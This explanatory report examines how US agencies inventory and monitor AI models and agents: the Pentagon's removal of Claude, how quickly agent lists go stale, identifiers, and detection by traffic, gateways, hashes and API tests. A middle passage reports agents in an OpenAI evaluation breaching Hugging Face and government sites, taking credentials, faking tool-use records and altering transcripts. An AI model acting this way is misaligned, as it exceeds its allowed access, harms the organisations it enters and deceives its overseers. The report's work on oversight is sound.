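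Some companies acted without waiting for a form. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March that several military contractors were already cutting ties with Anthropic. Some uses may therefore have ended before anyone recorded them, so the contractors' reports, even if the Pentagon published them, might not show everywhere Claude had been running in February.

### Was Claude still running in October?

Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, was one of the best-known military uses of Claude. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that it contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Officials knew without an inventory that Maven used Claude, but the public accounts of when Maven stopped using it are hard to reconcile.

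On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Several of the BBC's sources gave a later date, saying Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary of the BBC's report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had since stopped using Anthropic's products. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later told CBS the same, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore,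 2026).

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right. The sources described work in the military's main intelligence and data systems, which could include Maven and others. By Michael's account, about a tenth of the work still had to move in September, and a delay of a few days would have pushed it into October. "Transitioned" could also mean that a replacement was available in Maven while some units continued to use Claude. Or one of the accounts could be wrong. Michael was defending the department's progress, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. A dated record of which models each system called could settle the question, at least for officials with access to it.

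The 90% figure is difficult to interpret too. The Russian business site BFM.ru had already reported it on 26 August, in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, as the share of Anthropic's products that the department had removed. Michael used it two weeks later when discussing classified systems. He may have been rounding, or the two figures may measure different things. Counting products, systems or workloads would each give a different percentage.

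Whatever the unit, officials can calculate such a percentage only from the uses they have found. Suppose the Pentagon knew of 200 uses and had moved 180 of them. Based on those 200, it could report that it was 90% finished. If contractors' software contained another 50 uses that it didn't know about, the true figure would be 180 out of 250, or 72%, and the department's own records would not show the difference.

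### Reasons for the delay

The last reported use came just over seven months after Hegseth's order. Poor inventories don't account for all of that time, because agencies still have to remove a model after they find it.

Replacing Claude took time even where everyone knew it was running. In March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need over a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A former defence official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and would be painful to remove. Staff had to adapt prompts and workflows to a model that might respond differently, which a perfect inventory in February would not have prevented.

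The lawsuits and changing orders also gave people reasons to wait. An industry source told Washington Technology in the spring that members kept asking for official guidance but there was none. Davies's second memo moved the deadline by 27 days. A contractor that expected the courts to overturn the ban could reasonably have put off an expensive search.

Some parts of the Pentagon may not have been trying to remove Anthropic's models. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model after the ban. The article does not say whether the agency had an exemption. Rita Lin, the judge in California, mentioned the government's use of Mythos when she concluded that its stated security concerns were not earnest.

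Civilian agencies spent only about four weeks under the government-wide ban before Lin's temporary order in late March, which covered both the ban and the Pentagon's designation. Her final ruling in August permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The six-month deadline that NASA had promised to meet therefore never served as a final check on what civilian agencies had found.

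Some agencies were buying Claude again within months, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it through the reseller Carahsoft in May and July, according to records FedScoop found in SAM.gov, the government's contracting database. A purchase can appear there long before the next yearly AI inventory, so searching purchase records would be a sensible way to find direct subscriptions, although it would miss Claude inside a product sold under another name.

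Nobody can calculate what share of the government's Claude deployments the inventory captured, because there is no complete count to compare with its 25 listed uses. The Treasury's omission proves that the list was incomplete, but we don't know from it how many other agencies had similar gaps. It is also evidence about the AI use-case inventory rather than the FISMA system inventory.

Claude was also easier to find than many other models would be. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and agencies used the model through the company or a limited number of partners, including Amazon, Google and Palantir. Those companies could in principle check which customers were using it. Officials looking for an open-weight model would have no such supplier to ask. On the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic was the only AI company with models in use when the search began, so finding an AI model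 there usually meant finding Claude.

Even with a closed model, some use would not have appeared on any list or form. One official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, told Vincent in September that they personally paid for Claude. The official said they could finish in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems, but did not say whether this included government work. If it did, removing Claude from every system the department owned would not have affected that use.

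## Can an inventory keep up with agents?

Officials needed more than seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon, even though much of the software that used it stayed in place while they looked. An agent, however, may finish its work and disappear before anyone lists it.

### Why agents are hard to list

An office that wants a new database usually has to buy or build one, which gives security staff time to notice, but creating an agent can take minutes. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War announced that all 3 million of its personnel could build agents on the GenAI.mil platform without coding experience and share them with colleagues "for immediate deployment".

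An agent can also start other agents. If the payroll office asked one to check 400 payslips, it might start ten more, give each 40 payslips and collect the results. The ten new agents would shut down within minutes, and the office might never know they had run.

What an agent can affect depends more on its tools and credentials than on where its model runs. Two payroll agents could use the same model at the same address, even if one can only read the staff handbook and the other can change employees' bank details. A list of where models run would not distinguish between them, although a mistake by the second could send salaries to the wrong accounts. Officials therefore also need to know which systems each agent can act on.

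### How quickly a list goes out of date

A simple model shows how often an agency would have to update its list. Suppose a new agent replaces each one that ends, so the number running stays the same. Agents last L days on average, and staff make a perfect list of them every T days. Suppose also that lifetimes are exponentially distributed, so an agent that started yesterday is as likely to end tomorrow as one that started last year.

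After t days, a share e^(−t/L) of the listed agents is still running. Since the total hasn't changed, this is also the share of running agents that are on the list. Averaging it over the whole period between updates gives:

average share listed = (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))

The same formula works for ordinary systems and for single runs of an agent:

| Average lifetime | Yearly updates | Every 30 days | Weekly | Daily |
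|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 91% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 8% | 63% | 89% | 98% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

To keep an average of 90% of running systems and agents on the list, staff have to update it about five times per average lifetime. That is roughly once a year for systems that last five years, so the yearly update in section 3505(c) suits traditional systems fairly well. Agents that last 30 days require an update every six days, and runs that last ten minutes require one every two minutes.

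By the same formula, if an inventory is updated yearly and agents run for 30 days, an average of 92% of its entries would describe agents that had already stopped.

Most of the assumptions make the list look more complete than it would be in practice. If staff find only 80% of the agents each time, the 89% for weekly updates falls to 71%. If they also need 30 days to compile and publish each list, it falls to 26%. Growth lowers coverage too, because more of the running agents are new. If the number of agents doubled every 60 days, a weekly list compiled without omissions or delay would include 86% of them, and a yearly one 6%. If the number of agents stayed constant but each lasted exactly 30 days, the yearly figure would be 4% instead of 8%, while the weekly one would hardly change.

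A mixture of lifetimes has the opposite effect. Suppose nine in ten new agents last a day on average and one in ten lasts 291 days. The average is still 30 days, but a yearly list would include about 55% of the agents running at a typical moment, because 97% of those agents are long-lived. The list would still miss almost every one-day agent, so an agency could have a reasonable list of what is running now but very little record of what ran during the year.

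All these figures apply to a list that somebody compiles at intervals. If the software that creates an agent also adds it to the list, and closes the entry when the agent ends, how long the agent runs no longer matters. Automatic registration works much better than asking staff for updates every two minutes, but it covers only agents created with that software.

### How many agents does the Pentagon have?

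Pentagon users had built over 103,000 AI agents by mid-April 2026, in less than five weeks, according to a Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, gave a similar number but a shorter period at a conference that month, saying that "two weeks later, we have 100,000 agents" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). The two weeks is probably wrong, because Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, announced Google's Agent Designer tool for GenAI.mil on 10 March, more than six weeks before Glassman spoke. He may have been counting from a later event, since he had just mentioned that the Pentagon's AI office had started releasing agents.

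The 103,000 agents include every one that people had built, whether or not anyone was using it. The official separately counted more than 1.1 million sessions, with about 180,000 a week recently. A session is one person using one agent once. That averages about 11 sessions per agent, though an individual agent could have anywhere from a single session ever to thousands in a week.

The number has kept growing. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote in June that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the platform's first six months. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* puts the number at more than half a million, but Google, which sells the tool, sponsored that page. Neither source reports how many of the agents people still use.

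The Pentagon's exemption from the AI use-case inventory covers these agents, and civilian agencies' lists of uses provide no comparable number.

Breaking Defense reports that the agents have an authorization to operate for unclassified work. If the department lists GenAI.mil as a single system, one inventory entry could cover all of them. That entry would not show the number of agents, but the official could still give a count within weeks of the launch, presumably because the platform records each agent built on it. It may be harder to establish what those agents connect to. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping their workflows.

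### What should count as one entry?

An agency could list every run of an agent, or every *agent definition*, the saved instructions and settings from which runs start. It could also list the credentials that agents use, or only the platform that hosts them. GenAI.mil gives an idea of how many entries each choice would produce:

| One entry for each... | Entries for GenAI.mil | What an entry could show | What it could miss |
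|---|---|---|---|
| Run | About 180,000 new ones a week in April | Who used the agent, when, and what it did | Little, but there are too many to read |
| Agent definition | Over 103,000 by mid-April | Its owner, instructions, model and tools | Whether anyone uses it, and what it did |
| Credential | Not published | Which systems its holder can reach | Which agent or model is using it |
| Platform | One | Who is accountable, and which models are available | Everything about individual agents |

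Listing every GenAI.mil run, at 180,000 a week, would produce about 9.4 million records a year. A laptop could store them all at ten kilobytes each, but spending one minute reading each record would occupy about 75 full-time employees. Runs therefore belong in an automatic log that staff search when they need to.

A list of definitions is more useful for finding a model. If researchers found a flaw in a model, an official could search for every definition that named it, and a correction to a definition would apply to all its later runs. But an owner can give an agent a new tool at any time, so the platform would have to record each change with its date.

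An agent's credentials are the best guide to what it could damage. Officials can usually stop an agent from reaching a system by cancelling its credential there, even if they don't know which model it uses. This works well when every agent has its own credentials. If an agent uses a payroll clerk's login, the database will record its changes as the clerk's, and cancelling the login will also stop the clerk from working.

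The platform is the easiest of the four to list because it fits NIST's criteria for a system boundary, but it is also the least informative. In August the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. The same inventory entry could cover one company's models in July and three companies' in September.

No single unit is enough to answer every question, but an agency could link them. The FISMA inventory would list the platform, and the platform would keep a register of definitions, with the credentials each one uses and a log of its runs. An official looking for a model could then go from the inventory to the platform, then to the definitions that name the model, and then to the systems those definitions can reach.

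Staff shortages are another reason to automate the inventory. At the Agriculture Department, most AI uses had no matching authorization record. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that the department's IT security lead, Rudolf Rojas, called keeping a person involved in every AI task "untenable" because of cuts. A department without enough people to supervise its agents is unlikely to have enough to record them by hand. Rojas also wants agents to have "minimal privileges" and the department to monitor its networks and tools continuously. Restricting privileges would simplify the records, since an agent with access to one database needs only one line to describe that access.

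### Identifiers that travel with the agent

A platform's register is of little use to outsiders. If the payroll agent contacts a bank, the bank can't look the agent up in the department's records and may not know it is dealing with an agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session, its own identifier. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. User accounts can't distinguish instances, because one person can run many of them. Keys for online services usually identify a user or device, and only within one service.

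Each ID would contain a unique string and could include or link to details such as the organisation running the instance, its safety tests, earlier incidents and its instructions. The ID could also name the instance that started this one. If the payroll agent's ten helpers had such IDs, a bank that received a strange request from one of them could trace the request to the original agent and complain to the department.

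The organisation that runs the AI system would normally create the ID. Whoever deals with the instance would receive it, and auditors or regulators could obtain it later from records. An ID is reliable only if it is difficult to alter in transit, forge, or attach to a different instance. Chan and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to guard against forgery and existing standards to tie an ID to an AI system's output.

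*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists identifiers as one of three measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let an administrator restrict a program that is causing trouble. It also points out that a service that deals only with agents could require an ID from each, but a service that also deals with ordinary programs can't easily do so, because those programs have no IDs. A bank's payment gateway might be able to require IDs, but a public government website probably couldn't.

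NIST has begun work on the same problem inside organisations. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can act with little supervision, and NIST proposes adapting the methods organisations already use to manage accounts. Each organisation would presumably keep its own records. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, with more material to be added on a rolling basis, so agencies don't have a finished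 standard yet.

Software companies already sell directories of agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives agents identities in the directory where many organisations manage employee accounts. The customer's administrators control the directory, but agents built with another company's tools could be missing from it unless somebody registers them.

Privacy is the most serious objection to detailed identifiers. A record of every session could reveal that an employee had asked an agent about a medical condition or a complaint against a manager. Chan and colleagues suggest including a user's identity only where the stakes are high and showing some details only to the authorities, but they concede that it is hard to stop a recipient from passing information on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to pick out particular agents and their users.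 The objection is weaker for employees doing official work on government systems, where agencies already log what they do, than for members of the public whose details an agent handles.

Storing the records is cheap, so the main difficulty would be persuading thousands of vendors and services to adopt the same scheme. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where an AI system could have large effects, such as by making financial transactions. On that basis, the agent that can change bank details should have an ID, but the one that reads the handbook could do without one.

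Agents can also record their own work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but that developers can design them to produce detailed records automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to follow than human agents. But in 2026 some agents tampered with their records.

### Connections that nobody declared

In July 2026, agents taking part in an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. According to a follow-up letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Rep. Casar, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another and some 700 had joined the attack. The agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations continued. Investigators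 also found agents faking records of their tool use and trying to alter transcripts. A log of agent runs is therefore reliable only if the platform writes it and the agents can't change it.

The agents also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and of a user of another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found unauthorized activity, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on other websites.

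The affected organisations included four Australian government agencies, whose websites OpenAI's models accessed without permission in June, during training. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company found this in mid-August, when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told two of the agencies on 10 September and the others on 18 and 24 September. The most extensive case involved a Medicare statistics service. Someone had asked a test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, and the model ended up taking internal files and login credentials. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the agencies.

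American agencies had similar but less serious incidents. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The company found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to its non-public information.

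The same day, researchers told the Department of Education about an attempt to hack its civil rights data website. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported finding more than 200,000 requests to the site, dated 17 June, in a Portuguese web archive. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. The agents seem to have been looking up school statistics for a test of web research. The department said, 100 days after the requests, that it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

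Much of this activity is weak evidence about inventories. No agency lists each visitor to a public website as an interface, even though the site exchanges data with all of them. Human intruders also make undeclared connections, which a FISMA inventory was never meant to list.

The Medicare case is more relevant because OpenAI didn't know about the connection. A company that connects its software to a government system can normally tell the agency, but here the model made the connection while working on a harmless question, and OpenAI took about two months to find out. A federal agency could have the same problem with its own agents. The interface rule in section 3505(c) works when staff choose the connections, but if an agent can choose them during a task, the agency may learn of an interface only after it has closed.

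Documents can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. OpenAI describes a security test by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. An inventory based on the test's design would have shown no outside interface.

Identifiers might have shortened the delay at the Department of Education. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points towards OpenAI, but anyone could have written it. With a verified ID, the department would have known whom to call on 17 June. But an agent that is ignoring its limits may not present one. Cable and colleagues could not confidently attribute some similar activity on a Canadian government site to any company.

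Security specialists expect federal agencies to face accidents of this kind. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), the former CISA information chief Bob Costello suggests that one could begin with an agency's own authorized security testing. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor personally estimates the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10". Most of the specialists thought familiar security practices still applied. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, recommends technical controls that prevent an agent from reaching unauthorized systems, because an agent can get around instructions.

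Such controls would also make the inventory easier to maintain. If the network blocks every connection except those on an approved list, staff don't have to discover which interfaces an agent has opened, because it can open only those on the list. This is practical for a payroll agent that needs one database and one bank, but much harder for a research agent that has to search the open web. In either case, a configuration error like the one in Irregular's test would defeat the controls unless someone was also checking the traffic.

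## Can technical monitoring show where a model is running?

Checking the traffic is one of several ways to observe AI models without asking anyone to declare them. Declarations can miss AI use. In GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks*, Nick Marinos, who directs cybersecurity work at GAO, recalled that agency officials had little confidence in the AI totals they reported because companies kept adding AI to software the agencies already used. Some employees also don't disclose their use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI.

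Monitoring has gaps too, because each method shows only part of a deployment, such as a machine, a connection, an account or a model's answers.

### Scanning the agency's network

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01 requires civilian agencies to find the devices on their own networks. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA BOD 23-01 transforms FCEB agencies*, agencies had until 3 April 2023 to start searching for devices automatically every seven days and checking them for known weaknesses every 14 days. They must send the results of those checks to a federal dashboard within 72 hours, and be able to run an extra search within 72 hours if CISA asks for one. CISA didn't require any particular method, MeriTalk reported.

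CISA's *BOD 23-01* guidance describes two common ways to find devices. A scanning tool can contact every address in a range and record which ones reply, though this is feasible only on smaller networks that use the older IPv4 addresses. Or a sensor can monitor the network's traffic and record any new address. To check for weaknesses, a scanner then typically logs in to each device with a privileged account and lists its operating system, applications and open ports.

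If the payroll office installed an open-weight model on its own server, the weekly search should find the server. The fortnightly check might also find the program that runs the model, if the scanner recognises it. But the weights are a data file, and an ordinary scanner isn't designed to record which model the file contains.

The directive doesn't require that much detail. According to CISA guidance current in April 2025, the requirements do not cover software management, cloud software that outside companies manage, or short-lived assets such as *containers*, the self-contained packages in which much modern software runs. An agency could therefore comply fully and still have no record of a model in a container or a vendor's product.

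Agencies send their results to the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme (CDM), through which CISA has supplied security tools and dashboards since 2012. Federal News Network's *CISA's CDM to take on next cyber blind spot in the cloud* reports two figures from Matt House, who manages the programme, given in or before August 2024. He said that 94 civilian agencies were submitting data, and he estimated that median coverage was "well above 60% to 70%" of the assets in a given class of technology. At 70% coverage, a dashboard search for a piece of software would miss 30% of machines.

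GAO found that CDM was meeting two of its four goals, reducing known weaknesses and improving the response to incidents. It was only partly meeting the two that matter more for an inventory, which are giving the government a better view of its own security and streamlining FISMA reporting. GAO recommended that CISA address problems with data quality and update its guidance on managing cloud assets.

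CDM can still serve as a partial check on the system inventory. OMB and CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024) asks each agency how many systems it operates and puts CDM's count beside the answer. A large difference would be a reason to look for missing entries, but the two numbers aren't fully independent because agencies tag some of the CDM records themselves. CDM also supplies the average number of "unknown" devices and the share of devices scanned within 7, 14 and 30 days. The questions about systems and devices cover cloud services and unsupported software but not AI models.

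CISA's CDM programme may not start identifying AI models soon. *What's next for CISA's CDM program* (Starks, 2026) reports no plan to do so. In September 2026, the programme's deputy manager, Richard Grabowski, said its core goals were speed, connecting data across agencies and managing risk with reliable data.

### Reading traffic records

A program that calls a commercial model leaves traces on the agency's network. It normally has to look up the provider's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, before it can open an encrypted connection and send its request. The agency's DNS server can log the name the program looked up, and its firewall or web proxy can log the time, the address and the amount of data. Staff can then compare the names with a catalogue of AI services.

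The agency holds all these records, so it doesn't need help from the provider or the employee. It can also use them to block a service. CISA blocks ChatGPT on its own network, but its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, used it for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). An agency that can recognise a service well enough to block it can usually log the connections it allows.

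Traffic records show which company a program connects to more reliably than which model it uses. A connection to an address that Anthropic reserves for its API almost certainly involves Claude, but it doesn't reveal the version. If a program uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, the connection goes to Amazon, as it would for any other model on Bedrock. The model's name is usually inside the encrypted request, so an agency can read it only if its proxy decrypts the traffic.

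Catalogues are also incomplete. Canale and Soulis point out that Microsoft's discovery tool recognises more than 31,000 cloud applications but can't find any that are missing from its list. They add that network records don't show which program on a computer opened a connection. A laptop away from the office may not appear in the records, and a model that runs on the same machine as the program using it creates no outside traffic.

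To fill some of these gaps, Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that runs on each Windows computer. Every hour it checks which programs are connected to any of 184 listed AI services or address ranges, and whether those programs are running commands on the machine. It combines this with evidence such as installed software and settings files. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, using five repetitions.

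The workloads included what the researchers call *behavioural twins*, programs that act exactly like an agent but connect to a service with no AI in it. Two simpler detectors that relied only on programs' behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. This is good evidence that a detector needs to identify which service a program is using, but the test covered only one workstation, so it doesn't show how Agent Detector would perform across a department.

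Periodic scans can still miss short-lived agents. Agent Detector found an intermittently active agent in only about a third of its scans. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding such an agent, eight scans in a working day would find it at least once 96% of the time. But an agent that runs only once, for ten minutes, has about a one-in-six chance of being active during an hourly scan. Software that continuously logs every new program and connection could catch it, but the agency would have to store and search far more data.

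Researchers can also use encrypted traffic to tell models apart without decrypting it. A model sends its answer in small pieces, and their size and timing depend partly on the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) measures 176 such features and finds that they distinguish models. Canale and Soulis cite a benchmark of this kind that identified models with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each model.

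An agency would need detailed recordings of its traffic and a classifier trained on every model it wanted to recognise. Those recordings can also reveal what people are asking about, so the agency would be collecting sensitive information about its employees to learn a model's name. It could usually get the name more easily by controlling how requests reach the model.

### Sending requests through a gateway

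A *gateway* is a service that sits between an organisation's users and the companies that provide models. A person or program signs in to the gateway and requests a particular model. The gateway checks that the user has permission, records the request, forwards it to the provider, usually with the organisation's own key, and returns the answer. The gateway's operator can therefore log the user, time and model for every request without asking anyone to fill in a form.

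GSA's USAi and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil are shared entry points of this kind. That is probably why the Pentagon could count its agents so soon and GSA could withdraw Anthropic's models without a list of users.

A gateway log would be more useful for an inventory if each program had its own key and staff recorded which FISMA system each key belonged to. When researchers found a flaw in a model, an official could search the log for the model's name and find the affected systems and their owners. If all the programs in a department shared one key, the same search might show only that somebody in the department had used the model.

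The log may not identify the exact model version, because some requested names refer to whichever version is current. It also doesn't record requests that bypass the gateway, such as those from the official who paid personally for Claude despite having access to GenAI.mil, or from a vendor's product that calls a model from the vendor's own servers. An agency can reduce the first kind of bypass on its own network by blocking direct connections to known AI providers, so that programs must use the gateway. The vendor's calls never cross that network, so the agency has to get information about them from the companies involved.

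### Asking providers and cloud hosts

A provider that charges by usage has to know which account sent each request, which model processed it and how much text was involved. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer and its cloud partners can therefore list almost every account that uses it directly.

But the customer who pays may not be the final user. In the VA's case, Amazon's records could show that Andesite's account called Claude Sonnet. They would identify the VA only if Andesite used a separate account or label for each customer. Even then, the records might not show that the VA was reviewing security incidents, because a billing record doesn't need to include the purpose of the use.

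Resellers make the final user harder to trace. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that use their own keys to sell access to well-known models. The services appeared in 187 academic papers, many by authors in countries where the official service is unavailable. The model's developer would see the reseller's account, not the researcher's. Fifteen of the services had published no transparent information about who ran them, so an official could not easily ask for a customer list.

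Records are even less complete for open-weight models. A cloud company knows that a customer rented a machine with AI chips, but it doesn't normally know which weights the customer loaded. A website that distributes weights can log a download but not what happens to the file afterwards.

An agency can usually see the records for its own accounts, but it would need a contract, voluntary cooperation or a legal order to see its vendors' records. Both the agency and the provider may also want to check that the recorded name matches the model actually running.

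### Matching a file by its hash

The simplest check is for staff to calculate the hash, or digital fingerprint, of a file on their server and compare it with the hash of a known model's weights. A hash depends on every byte of a file, so if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, even if someone has renamed one of them.

A hash can't show that two files are nearly the same. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't link a lightly fine-tuned model to its original. Compressing a model also changes its hash, though the compressed model usually behaves much like the original. Compression stores each weight with less precision, which can shrink a model with seven billion weights from about 15 gigabytes to between 4 and 5.

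An agency could keep a list of hashes for popular models and their common compressed versions, then search its servers for matches. This would reliably find ordinary downloads, but it would miss a model that an office such as payroll had fine-tuned itself, because nobody outside that office would know the new copy's hash.

### Testing which model an API serves

An agency that calls an API receives only text, but it can compare that text with the output of a known model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) formalizes this problem. The tester can run a reference model as often as it likes but can send only a limited number of requests to the API. It must decide whether the API is serving the reference model, while keeping the risk of a false accusation below a fixed level.

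Honest providers make this difficult because they run the same model with different settings. One setting, called *temperature*, determines how often a model chooses less likely words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such differences:

1. The tester sends, for example, 200 prompts to the API and collects the answers.
2. It runs the claimed model on its own computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
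3. It finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look most normal, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
5. It flags the API if the count exceeds a limit, which was between five and eight out of 200 in the main tests.

The researchers set the limit by running the real model themselves with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. They tested 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving one open-weight model and nine serving another. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. One test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one AI chip.

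The researchers also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. The main exception was when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The test detected that substitute no more than 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. An agency relying on the test could therefore easily miss a provider's unannounced switch between two similar versions.

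The method is also poorly suited to vendors' products, which usually add their own instructions to a user's question. One endpoint in the study openly did this, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If an agency tested Andesite's product this way, a failed test might show only that Andesite had given the model instructions.

Mei and colleagues' test requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it for Claude or ChatGPT. They can instead compare a suspect service with the developer's official API. Zhang and colleagues did this for 24 endpoints from three resellers, using LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven of the endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight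 model.

Such a match is probabilistic, so Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints whose models they knew. Three served the advertised model and three served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model in 3% of its decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers have the same statistical distribution, had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% but missed 18.7% of substitutes.

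When substitution is rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 20 serve the wrong model. At LLMmap's measured rates, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 29, so most of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. A flag would therefore be a good reason to ask a provider for its records, but weak grounds for canceling its contract.

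### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its original

An official looking for a flawed model also needs to find the models made from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that such models inherit weaknesses. Prompts optimised to attack an original model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts optimised on unrelated models did.

Developers often don't record where a model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, and the site doesn't verify the parents that developers do list.

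*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another when the tester can only send them prompts. The tester picks random prompts whose next word is hard to predict and has the suspect model and its possible parent continue each one. The tester counts how often the two choose the same next token (a word or part of one), then does the same for the suspect and each of several unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, it probably derives from that parent.

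For example, payroll-helper might choose the same token as the suspected original on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest unrelated model on 250. The 42% match would mean little without the comparison to unrelated models, because any two language models choose the same token on some prompts.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the models they flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The models had at most four billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that many agencies use. The test can also fail if later training has heavily changed a model.

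*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to a newer collection of 176 models in 16 families. The test found 146 of the 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons with unrelated originals. If an agency had 1,000 deployments, 20 of which came from a flawed model, a test with these rates would find about 18 of the 20 and raise less than one false alarm on average. That would be accurate enough for a first search, but only among deployments the agency had already found and could query.

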